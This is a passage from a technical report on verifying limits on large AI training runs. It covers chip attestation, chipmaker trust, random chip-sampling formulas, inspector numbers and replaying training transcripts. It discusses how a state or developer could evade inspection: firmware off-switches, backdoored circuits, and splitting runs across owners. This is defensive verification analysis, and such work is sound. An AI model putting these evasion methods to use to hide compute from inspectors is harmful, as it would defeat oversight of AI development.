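Nvidia's data-centre chips already have secure boot and attestation, but for a different purpose, which is to protect the data of customers who rent chips and often don't want the cloud company to see it. Confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced on the H100, keeps the data in a protected area that the cloud company's software cannot read, and lets customers check the GPU before they use it. As in the snapshot proposal, the adversary is the party that operates the hardware. However, Nvidia's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip to probe its memory, and a Verifier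 would have to consider these.

Gu and colleagues worked out how attestation proceeds on an H100. The customer's software first obtains a chain of five certificates, which links the individual chip to Nvidia's root certificate, and checks with an Nvidia service that all five are still valid. It then requests a signed report from the GPU. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The software compares these hashes with reference values from another Nvidia service, and a mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. This procedure could also confirm that a chip has snapshot firmware, if such firmware existed.

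The protection has recently expanded from single GPUs to small groups. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 encrypts neither its main memory nor its direct links to other GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between GPUs and attestation for the whole system in Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined the B300, a Blackwell chip that can form protected groups of up to eight GPUs. Customers still cannot use attestation to confirm which software manages the links within a group or how the switches route data. This gap matters less for snapshots than for a limit on how many chips may work together, because each chip records its own memory.

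Outsiders cannot easily judge how secure the system is. Most of the firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how the system works from patents, experiments, open-source drivers and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. They also scanned the addresses through which a host computer can control an H100. With confidential computing switched on, almost all appeared empty, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what each one does. The researchers also found weaknesses in how the system protects communication between the CPU and GPU, and reported them to Nvidia.

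Ansari concludes that developers could build on commercial attestation in the near term, but a version that can resist a state with physical access still needs research. He rates physical inspection as ready now. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips will be robust enough, partly for commercial reasons, since stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release.

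### When one side controls the chipmaker

All of these checks depend on the chipmaker being honest. On the H100, Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies each chip's identity and supplies the reference values for attestation. This may be acceptable when a government checks companies on its own territory, since it also has authority over a domestic chipmaker. Trusting the chipmaker is less reassuring when the Prover designs its own chips, as Google does.

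An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder. The US government might order Nvidia to sign firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. Chinese inspectors would then find a valid signature, the expected measurements and undamaged packaging. American inspectors would have the same problem with chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker and a Prover might collude in this way, and considers a complete defence against supply-chain attacks beyond the proposal's scope.

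The Prover may distrust the chipmaker too. Snapshot firmware can read a chip's memory and pause its work, so a state that buys foreign chips may suspect that someone could use the firmware for espionage or sabotage.

Baker and colleagues propose that the chip stop accepting the chipmaker's old signing key and that the Verifier approve firmware instead. A Prover is unlikely to let a rival install whatever firmware it likes, so the chip would probably have to require signatures from both sides. The two sides would also need to agree on the correct measurements for attestation, perhaps by jointly running a compliant startup in a protected environment.

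These steps do not help if the backdoor is in the circuits. A malicious chip could report the expected measurements regardless of which firmware it was running. To check for this, the Verifier could take apart a random sample of chips. Technicians remove a chip's layers one by one, scan each with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the design the chipmaker disclosed. The industry already uses such methods to investigate faults and patent disputes. The Verifier also has to search the design for backdoors, since a chip that matches a malicious design would pass the comparison.

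Scanning a chip's circuits is slow and expensive. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so one complete scan could use up 100 chips, or $3 million worth of H100s at the price they assume. Scanning only the security components would be faster but could miss a backdoor elsewhere. The scan also destroys the chips, so inspectors can only infer that the remaining chips have the same circuits. The chipmaker would also have to reveal valuable trade secrets.

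Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, verification built into AI chips will have flaws that let a Prover get around it, though they do not rule out that existing mechanisms are secure enough. They also consider separate monitoring devices outside the chip, partly because it is difficult to trust the chipmaker.

### Open roots of trust

A root of trust is the part of a chip where the other security checks start, and it usually protects the chip's secret keys. Shavit recommends open-source designs for it, which a government can examine for backdoors even if it distrusts the chipmaker. Shavit names two such projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, and both have advanced since 2023.

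OpenTitan chips are already in commercial products. Nuvoton began producing them in February 2025, according to OpenTitan. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that they were available in Chromebooks and that Google expected to deploy them in its data centres later that year. The chips can check firmware with a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. This matters because, as Ansari notes, chips with built-in cryptography may need replacing if someone breaks the method they use.

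OpenTitan has also undergone the kind of outside testing a Verifier would want. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested the chip on the assumption that an attacker would be highly capable and have physical access to it. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how staff exposed the circuits with chemicals and precision milling, and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to try to cause errors. They also tried to extract secret keys by measuring the chip as it worked. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the tests led to several hardening measures. Other laboratories can repeat the tests because the methods are public.

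Caliptra is more directly relevant to AI chips because chipmakers build it into larger processors. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists GPUs among the component's intended uses. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025. Microsoft reports broad adoption. CHIPS Alliance's (2026) programme for an industry summit in October 2026 includes speakers from Nvidia, AMD and Google and describes work on version 2.2, but it mentions no AI chip that ships with Caliptra.

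The programme also describes a way for data-centre operators to install their own identity certificates on chips. A Verifier might depend less on the chipmaker by doing something similar. But the certificate would still be tied to the chip's existing identity, so it could not correct a false identity installed at the factory.

An open design does not prove that the factory followed it. The Verifier would still have to take samples apart and check that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip, since Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy. CHIPS Alliance deliberately kept Caliptra's scope small, and its central task is to measure firmware, not to judge what the firmware does. If the snapshot firmware contained a hidden off-switch, a genuine root of trust would measure it correctly and the backdoor would remain, so both sides would also need to examine that firmware. Nobody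 can add Caliptra to chips already in data centres, so for those a Verifier would have to rely on the existing root of trust or on equipment outside the chip.

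## How many chips inspectors must examine

Random inspection works only if the sample is large enough to include at least one chip from the forbidden run. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors must pick for a given chance of success. The calculation uses eight quantities:

- H, the number of FLOPs above which a run counts as large
- a, the FLOPs that one chip performs per day
- C, the number of chips the Prover owns
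- T, the length of the run in days
- T_m, the number of days from one inspection round to the next
- f, the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day
- s, the number of chips inspectors sample in each round
- p, the detection probability, or the chance that they find at least one chip with evidence of the run

One example uses a limit of 10^26 FLOPs and treats the whole world as a single Prover with 20 million H100s. Each chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs per day and saves 0.1 snapshots per day. The run lasts 90 days, inspections occur every 30 days, and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of detection.

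### Deriving the formula

A run of H FLOPs that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, or 12,860 in the example. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part, H/(aTC), or about 1 in 1,555.

Taking part is not enough, because the chip must also have saved a snapshot. After one inspection period of training, the chance of this is 1 − e^(−fT_m), or 95%. The chance that one sampled chip provides evidence is therefore

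q = (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT_m)),

or about 1 in 1,637. A sampled chip provides no evidence with probability 1 − q. If the inspectors choose each chip independently, all s chips in a round provide no evidence with probability (1 − q)^s. The run lasts for T/T_m rounds, three in the example, and it escapes only if every round misses it. So the detection probability is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(sT/T_m).

Moving the 1 to the other side, taking logarithms and solving for s gives

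s = (ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)) × (T_m / T).

In the example, inspectors need 1,256 chips per round, or about 15,300 a year.

The derivation in Shavit's appendix contains an error. It subtracts the chance that one round misses the run from 1, then raises the result to the power of the number of rounds. This gives the chance that every round detects the run, but the Verifier needs only one to do so. The correct calculation raises the chance of a miss to that power first, then subtracts the result from 1. In the example, a single round detects the run 54% of the time, so three rounds detect it 90% of the time, not the 15% that the mistaken expression gives. The appendix uses the correct expression in the next line, so the final formula is unaffected.

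The formula becomes simpler when q is small, because ln(1 − q) is then almost equal to −q and the length of the run cancels out:

samples per year ≈ (365aC / H) × ln(1 / (1 − p)) / (1 − e^(−fT_m)).

The first factor is the number of runs of size H that the Prover's chips could complete in a year if they did nothing else, which is about 6,300 in the example. The rest of the expression comes to 2.4 for a detection probability of 90%, so inspectors must examine about 2.4 chips for each large run those chips could complete. This rises to 4.8 for 99% and 7.3 for 99.9%.

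Faster detection requires more samples. With an inspection every 10 days, only 63% of the chips in a run would have a snapshot by the first inspection, and the formula gives 23,000 samples a year. For long runs, the formula slightly overstates the number needed, because the hashes stay on the chips and inspectors find more of them in each later round.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* uses a formula of the same form for checking a fine-tuning job. If a customer checks each block of the computation with probability π and the company has falsified k blocks, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − π)^k. The strength of the check therefore depends on the smallest number of blocks that a cheater has to falsify. For chips, the corresponding number is the smallest number of chips that can complete a large run.

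### Why the guarantee starts at twice the limit

A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation, and a run that goes only slightly over leaves very little time for a chip to save one that does. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. In the formula, H and T describe the second half of such a run, when every snapshot shows a model already over the limit.

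Inspectors can still catch smaller violations, but with lower probability. If they take enough samples to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 2H, they have roughly a 21% chance of detecting a run of 1.1H, a 68% chance for 1.5H, and a 99% chance for 3H.

Shavit suggests that missing a violation smaller than 2H may matter little, because a model's error falls at best logarithmically as training compute grows. If it does matter, the Verifier can use H/2 in place of H, so that the guarantee starts at H. This doubles the number of samples. Snapshots from runs between H/2 and H would also have to count as evidence, so the rules would need to set the legal limit at H/2.

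### The figures from 2023

Shavit applied the formula to past models and to projected larger ones. These are some of the results, for H100s and a detection probability of 90%:

| Training run | FLOPs | H100s for a one-year run | Samples a year, 1,000 chips | Samples a year, 100,000 chips | Samples a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
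| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The last two rows are estimates for training models with 280 billion and one trillion weights. A Prover with 1,000 chips could not complete the larger run in a year.

Training GPT-3 takes 3,634 days on one H100, or about a year on 10. If the Prover has 1,000 chips, those 10 are about 1% of its stock. After 30 days, 95% of the chips used for the run have a snapshot, so q is 0.00946. Dividing ln(0.1) by ln(1 − 0.00946) gives 242.2, which rounds up to the 243 samples shown in the table.

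This calculation assumes a one-year run and a 30-day inspection period. The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but that seems to be the inspection period, T_m. If the run itself took 30 days, it would need 121 chips and the answer would be about 229. The discrepancy matters only when a run uses a sizeable share of the Prover's chips.

For a run of a given size, the Verifier must sample a nearly constant fraction of the Prover's chips. To find a run the size of PaLM, it would have to examine about 3% of all chips each year, whether the Prover owned 1,000 or 10 million. For a run the size of GPT-3, it would have to examine 24%. The Verifier can examine only a few chips if the limit is high compared with the total computing power of the Prover's stock, but not otherwise.

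### The same calculation for 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives a similar figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

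The figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. If that applied to the whole stock of chips, the example would need about 10,000 to 23,000 samples a year. A working chip directory would replace the estimated stock with a count.

The 20 million figure probably describes the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's ownership data stop, and the stock has also grown since then. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reported that total computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 over a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the stock could reach about 200 million chips by the end of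 2028.

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The last column uses Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year and rounds up.

| Change from the example | Samples a year, p = 90% | Samples a year, p = 99% | Inspectors, p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,300 | 30,600 | 16 |
| Stock of 52 million H100-equivalents | 39,700 | 79,500 | 40 |
| Stock of 200 million H100-equivalents | 153,000 | 306,000 | 153 |
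| Limit of 10^25 FLOPs | 153,000 | 306,000 | 153 |
| Limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOPs | 3,100 | 6,100 | 4 |
| Training in 8-bit arithmetic | 30,600 | 61,100 | 31 |
| Chips reach 40% of full speed | 6,100 | 12,200 | 7 |
| 0.01 snapshots per chip per day | 56,000 | 112,000 | 57 |

The compute limit has the largest effect on the number of samples required. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs requires ten times as many samples as the 10^26 in the US state laws. A limit of 5 × 10^26 would require a fifth as many as the US threshold. That is about the size of Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

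Whether the number of samples rises or falls over time depends on whether the limit changes. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the limit rose at that pace while the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the number of samples would fall by almost half each year. With a fixed limit, it would rise 2.6-fold a year. Better algorithms would increase the number further if the Verifier wanted to keep catching models of a given ability, because developers could train them with less compute and the Verifier would have to lower the limit.

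The last row shows how many more chips inspectors must examine if the snapshot rate is reduced to avoid stalling large runs. The formula overstates this increase for a 90-day run, because it treats every round as if the chips held only the first 30 days of snapshots. Counting the hashes that accumulate on the chips lowers the figure from 56,000 to about 33,000, still more than twice as many as in the example.

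### Chip speed and idle time

Shavit assumes that every chip works at full speed throughout the run. This is deliberately pessimistic, because a real run needs more chips, which makes inspectors more likely to find one. A reader's calculation under *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* assumes that chips reach 40% of their full speed. At 40%, the run in the example would need 32,150 chips instead of 12,860, and 6,100 samples a year would be enough. But a Verifier that relied on the 40% figure would lose part of its guarantee if the Prover found a way to use its chips more efficiently.

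Lower numerical precision has the opposite effect. Chips can usually perform twice as many operations when each number has half as many bits. The example's value of a is for 16-bit arithmetic, but leading developers now widely use 8-bit operations for training, and Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations. If the rule counts all operations equally, an 8-bit run reaches the limit with half as many chips, so the Verifier needs twice as many samples.

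The number of samples rises only when the Prover's total computing power does. Replacing old chips with faster ones doesn't by itself change it. If each new chip does the work of two old ones and the Prover has half as many, a given run still uses the same share of the stock.

A mixture of fast and slow chips makes sampling more difficult. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, so each TPU has 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Suppose a Prover trained its forbidden model on these TPUs while nearly all the other chips in a stock of 20 million were H100s. The run would use only 5,144 chips, and inspectors who picked every chip with equal probability would need about 38,000 samples a year. They can avoid the extra samples by picking chips in proportion to their speed, so that a TPU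 is 2.5 times as likely to be in the sample as an H100. The chance of finding the run then depends on its share of the stock's computing power, and 15,300 samples are again enough.

### Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

A Prover might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips over a longer period. Each inspection would be less likely to find one, but the run would have to survive more inspections. Shavit compares the two effects, assuming for simplicity that every chip in the run has a snapshot. Let b be the share of the Prover's chips that the original run uses, and let the Prover spread the run over k times as long. With s samples in each original training period, the detection probability is

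p(k) = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks).

This hardly changes with k when b is small. Shavit calculated the reduction for runs that originally used up to 20% of the chips and for k up to 100, starting from a detection probability of 90%, and it was always below 5%. In the worst of these cases, the detection probability falls to about 87%.

The result does not hold for every run. If the original run uses half of the Prover's chips, spreading it out far enough can reduce detection from 90% to 81%, a relative drop of 10%. The relative drop reaches 5% when the original run uses about 30% of the chips. This mainly matters for Provers with small stocks of chips, and a Verifier can compensate with little extra work, because detecting a run that uses half of the chips with 90% probability takes only three or four samples.

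The delay hurts the Prover more than the lower chance of detection helps. A 90-day run on a hundredth of the chips would take almost 25 years. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer frontier runs. But it also treats the length of a run as a drawback, because hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

The opposite strategy is to use so many chips for such a short time that most of them never save a snapshot. Shavit proves that this cannot reduce the chance of detection. A run of a given size takes the same total chip time however the Prover divides it, so the expected number of snapshots stays the same. Second or third snapshots from the same chip do little to help inspectors find it. Spreading the run over more chips produces fewer of these repeats, so more chips hold evidence.

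Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOPs in 1.7 days at full speed, and about 107,000 of them (15%) would save a snapshot in that time. The same work spread over 30 days would need 38,580 chips and leave evidence on about 36,700 of them. The fast run would therefore be almost three times as easy to find, but the Prover would have the model before any inspector arrived.

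The printed proof omits a factor of ln b from a derivative, where b is e^(−fT). The result still holds after the correction. If x is the expected number of snapshots per chip, the corrected derivative is 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), which is never negative because e^x is always at least 1 + x.

A run that starts midway between two inspections has less time to leave snapshots before the next one. Shavit estimates that this delays detection by at most one inspection period, since the hashes remain on the chips after the run ends.

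### When several owners share a run

Inspectors need far fewer samples for one company than for the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates about 1 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. If a Prover has 2 million H100s, inspectors who take 1,530 samples a year would have a 90% chance of detecting a run at the 10^26 limit.

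That guarantee fails if the Prover contributes only part of the chips for a shared run. Suppose ten Provers own 2 million chips each and divide a run equally. If inspectors take 1,530 samples a year from just one Prover, they have only a 21% chance of detecting the run. If they inspect all ten at the same rate, the chance returns to 90%, because they take 15,300 samples in total, the number the formula requires for 20 million chips. One sampled chip from the run is enough to detect it, because the transcript behind the chip's snapshot must account for the whole run, not just one owner's share.

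Shavit is most concerned about this in international agreements, where a government could make several companies take part. The proposed solution is to monitor all Provers continuously and treat them as a single Prover with the world's entire stock of chips. This requires many more samples than auditing one company, so Shavit expects it to be practical only for the largest runs.

Chip owners can also share a run without intending to hide it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The owner of a sampled chip may therefore know little about the run on it and would have to get the transcript from its customer. A domestic regulator that inspected only the developers' own chips would miss most of their work.

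Global monitoring is easier to organise because a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But inspecting only these five would not be enough. If inspectors sampled their chips at the rate that gives a 90% chance of detection when applied worldwide, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a run spread evenly over all owners, and no chance of detecting one that used only other companies' chips.

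### Whether the samples are independent

The formula treats each sampled chip as a separate random choice from the Prover's whole stock, so it allows the same chip to be picked twice. Inspectors would not normally examine a chip twice in a round, so they would need slightly fewer samples than the formula gives. If 10 of 1,000 chips were incriminating, a 90% chance of finding at least one would require 229 samples with repeats and 205 without. With 20 million chips, the difference is negligible.

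A chip that passes one inspection must remain eligible for the next. Otherwise, the Prover would know it could safely use that chip for a forbidden run. Chips that the Prover reports as lost or destroyed also need to remain eligible for selection, because they might hold incriminating snapshots. Shavit proposes an investigation if one Prover loses many chips.

Grouping the samples by location can weaken the guarantee much more. Suppose a Prover has 100 data centres of equal size, and a forbidden run fills one of them. Inspectors who pick 1,000 chips at random from the entire stock are almost certain to find the run. If they instead pick ten data centres at random and examine 100 chips in each, they have only a 10% chance of finding it. Examining more chips at those ten sites would not raise that chance, because it depends on whether the data centre with the run is among the ten.

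Inspectors should therefore draw the serial numbers first and then travel to the chips. Many of the selected chips will still share a site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. In a monthly sample of 1,256 chips, about 550 would be at these sites, an average of six to seven per site. The other 700 or so would be spread over a larger number of less visible places and could take most of the travel time.

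The Verifier may also want to sample some chips more heavily than others. In the fine-tuning checks of *Trusting What You Cannot See*, altered training data affects only the inputs, so checking inputs alone detects it more often and with less work than checking all parts of the computation equally. Large runs need fast connections between chips, so a Verifier could similarly concentrate on big, well-connected clusters. It would still have to sample other chips at a meaningful rate, or a Prover could move its run to chips that inspectors rarely examine.

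The Prover must also be unable to predict which chips will be drawn. Snapshots help because they record past activity. Once the Verifier announces the serial numbers, the Prover can no longer change which chips took part in the run. The formula also assumes that inspectors always notice tampering. If they noticed it only half the time, and the Prover had tampered with every chip in the run, inspectors would need about twice as many samples.

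### How many inspectors this takes

Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need to detect runs of about 10^25 FLOPs with 90% probability. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021 and has since grown to 350, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

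The assumed stock equals 30 million H100s, which Shavit expected the world to take several more years to reach. If the estimate of 52 million for the end of 2026 is right, the stock has already passed that level. Detecting a run of 10^25 FLOPs would now take about 400 inspectors, or about 800 (more than twice the IAEA's current number) if developers train in 8-bit arithmetic. A much smaller agency could detect a run of 10^26 FLOPs, which would take about 40 inspectors, or 80 with 8-bit training.

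These estimates depend heavily on how many chips an inspector can examine in a year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. Divided among 280 inspectors, that is about 50 days each. An inspector who examined four or five chips a day for 50 days a year would check 200 to 250 chips, not 1,000. The 15,300 samples in the original example would then require about 70 inspectors instead of 16. Bringing the chips to a central site would reduce travel, and Shavit had this arrangement in mind when suggesting 1,000 or more.

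The number of site visits looks manageable. Visiting the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database every month would take about 1,000 visits a year. For comparison, the IAEA reports carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

Each snapshot found on a sampled chip also needs a matching training transcript. At 0.1 snapshots per day, each sampled chip holds on average three snapshots from the past 30 days, so 15,300 samples produce about 46,000 snapshots a year.

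## Training records and how they are re-run

For each snapshot on a sampled chip, the Prover has to produce the weight shard that matches the hash. The Verifier can learn very little from the shard alone. Shavit points out that the Verifier does not know the values in the other shards, or even how many there are. Five billion weights could be an entire small model or one two-hundredth of a trillion-weight model, and they do not show how many training steps produced them.

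The training transcript connects the shard to a particular run. If a declared run produces this shard, it is probably the run that took place. Once the Verifier has checked that it does, it can work out the size of the model, count the training steps and examine the data. Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The Verifier therefore repeats only short stretches of the run.

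### What the record contains

Shavit writes the transcript as T = {M, D, W}:

- M is everything apart from the data that someone needs to repeat the run, such as the code, the learning rate, the random seed and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Choi and colleagues add details of the software and hardware, because these affect rounding.
- D is the training data, divided into batches and in the order the run used them.
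- W is the series of checkpoints. Each one includes the optimizer state as well as the weights, because the next training step depends on the optimizer's running averages of earlier adjustments.

Developers of large models already save checkpoints regularly. The only changes to training that Choi and colleagues' method requires are fixing the data order and starting seeds, and storing the seeds used along the way.

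The order of the data takes up little space if the software derives it from a seed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, designed for outside auditing, that was trained this way. To resume at any point, the software needs only a small record of the number of documents taken from each source, the state of the random number generator and a few leftovers. The order also stays the same on any number of GPUs, whereas in many training programs it changes with the number of GPUs. That would be a problem if the neutral cluster re-running the training were smaller than the Prover's.

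### What it costs to keep

Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, shows roughly how large a modern transcript is. It has about a trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Raschka reports in *inkling architecture benchmark notes* that its main training phase used 45 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text and other data. At four bytes each, these would take up 180 TB, though images and video could need more. The company also collected over 30 million attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning. If each were 10,000 tokens long, they would add only 1.2 TB.

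Checkpoints take up far more space. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. With four bytes for the weight and four for each average, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is 12 TB. Inkling mostly uses another optimizer, Muon, which keeps only one average per weight, so its checkpoints would be closer to 8 TB.

The table below gives rough figures for 12 TB checkpoints. It assumes a run of 10^26 FLOPs on 45 trillion tokens, with 50 million tokens per step, or 900,000 steps. It uses the earlier prices of $90 for a 2 TB drive and $2 per H100-hour. At that hourly price, the run would cost about $56 million in chip time if the chips ran at full speed.

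| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Cost of drives | Share of chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 10.8 PB | $0.49 million | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9,000 | 108 PB | $4.9 million | 9% |
| 1 | 900,000 | 10,800 PB | $486 million | 870% |

Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in their main experiments, and Donaghy and colleagues published one every 100 steps. The wider spacing keeps the overhead near the 1% that Shavit thinks Provers would readily accept. But the Verifier then has to repeat more steps between checkpoints, which gives rounding errors longer to build up. *OVIG* cut the storage for one model by a factor of 1,996 by saving data every 2,000 steps instead of every step, which made replays longer.

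Another way to save space is to delete checkpoints early. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a hash of all checkpoints from one pass through the data, and a random draw then selects the segments the trainer must keep. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. It would not work well with chip snapshots, because the Prover doesn't know which chips inspectors will choose months later. If the example run lasts 90 days on 12,860 chips, with 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the chips save about 129 snapshots in every 1,000-step segment. Any of these could be on a sampled chip, so the Prover has to keep every checkpoint.

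Inspectors may sample any chip, so the Prover must keep transcripts even for small runs, including failed experiments that lasted an afternoon. These transcripts need little storage, since a checkpoint of a billion-weight model is only 12 GB, but keeping complete records of every experiment would burden researchers. Shavit therefore suggests future research into other ways to prove that a chip took part only in a short run.

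The Verifier could at least repeat some small runs in full. A run of 10^20 FLOPs takes one H100 a little over a day. If each of the 46,000 snapshots from a year of inspections came from a different run of this size, about 146 H100s could repeat all of those runs in a year.

### Repeating a segment

The method comes from Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers prove they had trained a model. As Shavit describes it, the developer saves a transcript during training. Someone who steals the final weights could not easily produce this transcript, because they would not know the order of the data or the intermediate weights. The Verifier checks that the starting weights look random, then repeats selected segments of the run.

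For a snapshot, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The Prover gives the Verifier hashes of the transcript, so that it cannot change the transcript later.
2. The Verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, which are k training steps apart.
3. The Prover loads the first checkpoint, the settings and the declared data for those k steps into the neutral cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
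4. The cluster carries out the k steps and arrives at its own version of the second checkpoint, Ŵᵢ.
5. The cluster measures the distance between Ŵᵢ and the declared Wᵢ. The segment passes if the distance is below a set tolerance.

Another replay, from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, links the transcript to the stored shard. The other replays test whether the transcript is genuine up to that point. A chip that took part in a 90-day run would have nine snapshots on average, and the declared run has to match all of them.

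The cluster needs the whole model to recompute even one shard, because the adjustment to each weight depends on the other weights. In the example, the 12 TB of weights and optimizer state would fill the memory of 150 H100s. Those chips would take almost nine days at full speed to repeat 1,000 steps.

### How close is close enough

The size of an acceptable difference depends on how far the weights moved. A difference of 0.2 is small if they moved by 10 during the segment, but not if they moved by 0.3. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the distance between the two results by the average distance that the weights moved in the original and the repetition:

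error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖₂ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖₂ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖₂)]

If both moved by 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. With so many weights, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so if both moved equally far in unrelated directions, the error is about 1.41. The largest possible error is 2, when they move in opposite directions.

A segment is (ε, δ)-reproducible if an honest repetition has an error below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. With ε as the tolerance, the segment's false-reject rate is below δ. A lower tolerance detects smaller changes to the training but rejects more honest segments.

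Verifiers can set the tolerance by measuring how much honest repetitions differ. Nguyen and colleagues do this with the Verifier's own training run. *OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights and sets its limits from honest runs on different GPUs. Its highest measured false-reject rate was below 0.5% with fixed training settings and 1.1% when the same limits were applied to other datasets, GPUs and settings. If each honest segment failed independently at a rate of 0.5%, an audit of 20 segments would wrongly reject about 10% of honest transcripts, so a Verifier would need to investigate a failed segment further before accusing anyone.

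Choi and colleagues tested whether re-running training can reveal undeclared data. They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and added undeclared data to one 1,000-step segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data in the form of computer code. They used four random seeds and compared the results with the differences between honest repetitions. Re-running the segment revealed even the 5% additions.

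A single distance can still fail to reveal a change to a few weights. If an honest re-run shifts each of a billion weights by about 0.000001, the total distance is 0.032. Changing one weight by 0.01, ten thousand times the usual shift, increases that total by only 5%. This is one reason *OVIG* examines how the differences are distributed across the model as well as their overall size.

### Why honest runs differ

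Honest repetitions usually don't match exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. The Verifier therefore has to set the tolerance above zero.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can vary when many parts of the chip add their results to a shared total as soon as each finishes. Running calculations in parallel does not by itself change the order. In a test from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on a GPU. Most operations in a language model can keep the order fixed with almost no loss of speed. The main exception is in training, when the chip calculates adjustments for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. One widely used program avoids the problem there by recalculating some results, which takes 40% more FLOPs for this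 operation.

Communication between GPUs is another cause of differences between runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes training runs that started from the same model and used the same seed and the same division across GPUs, but produced different weights. The software had not fixed the order of additions in attention or between GPUs.

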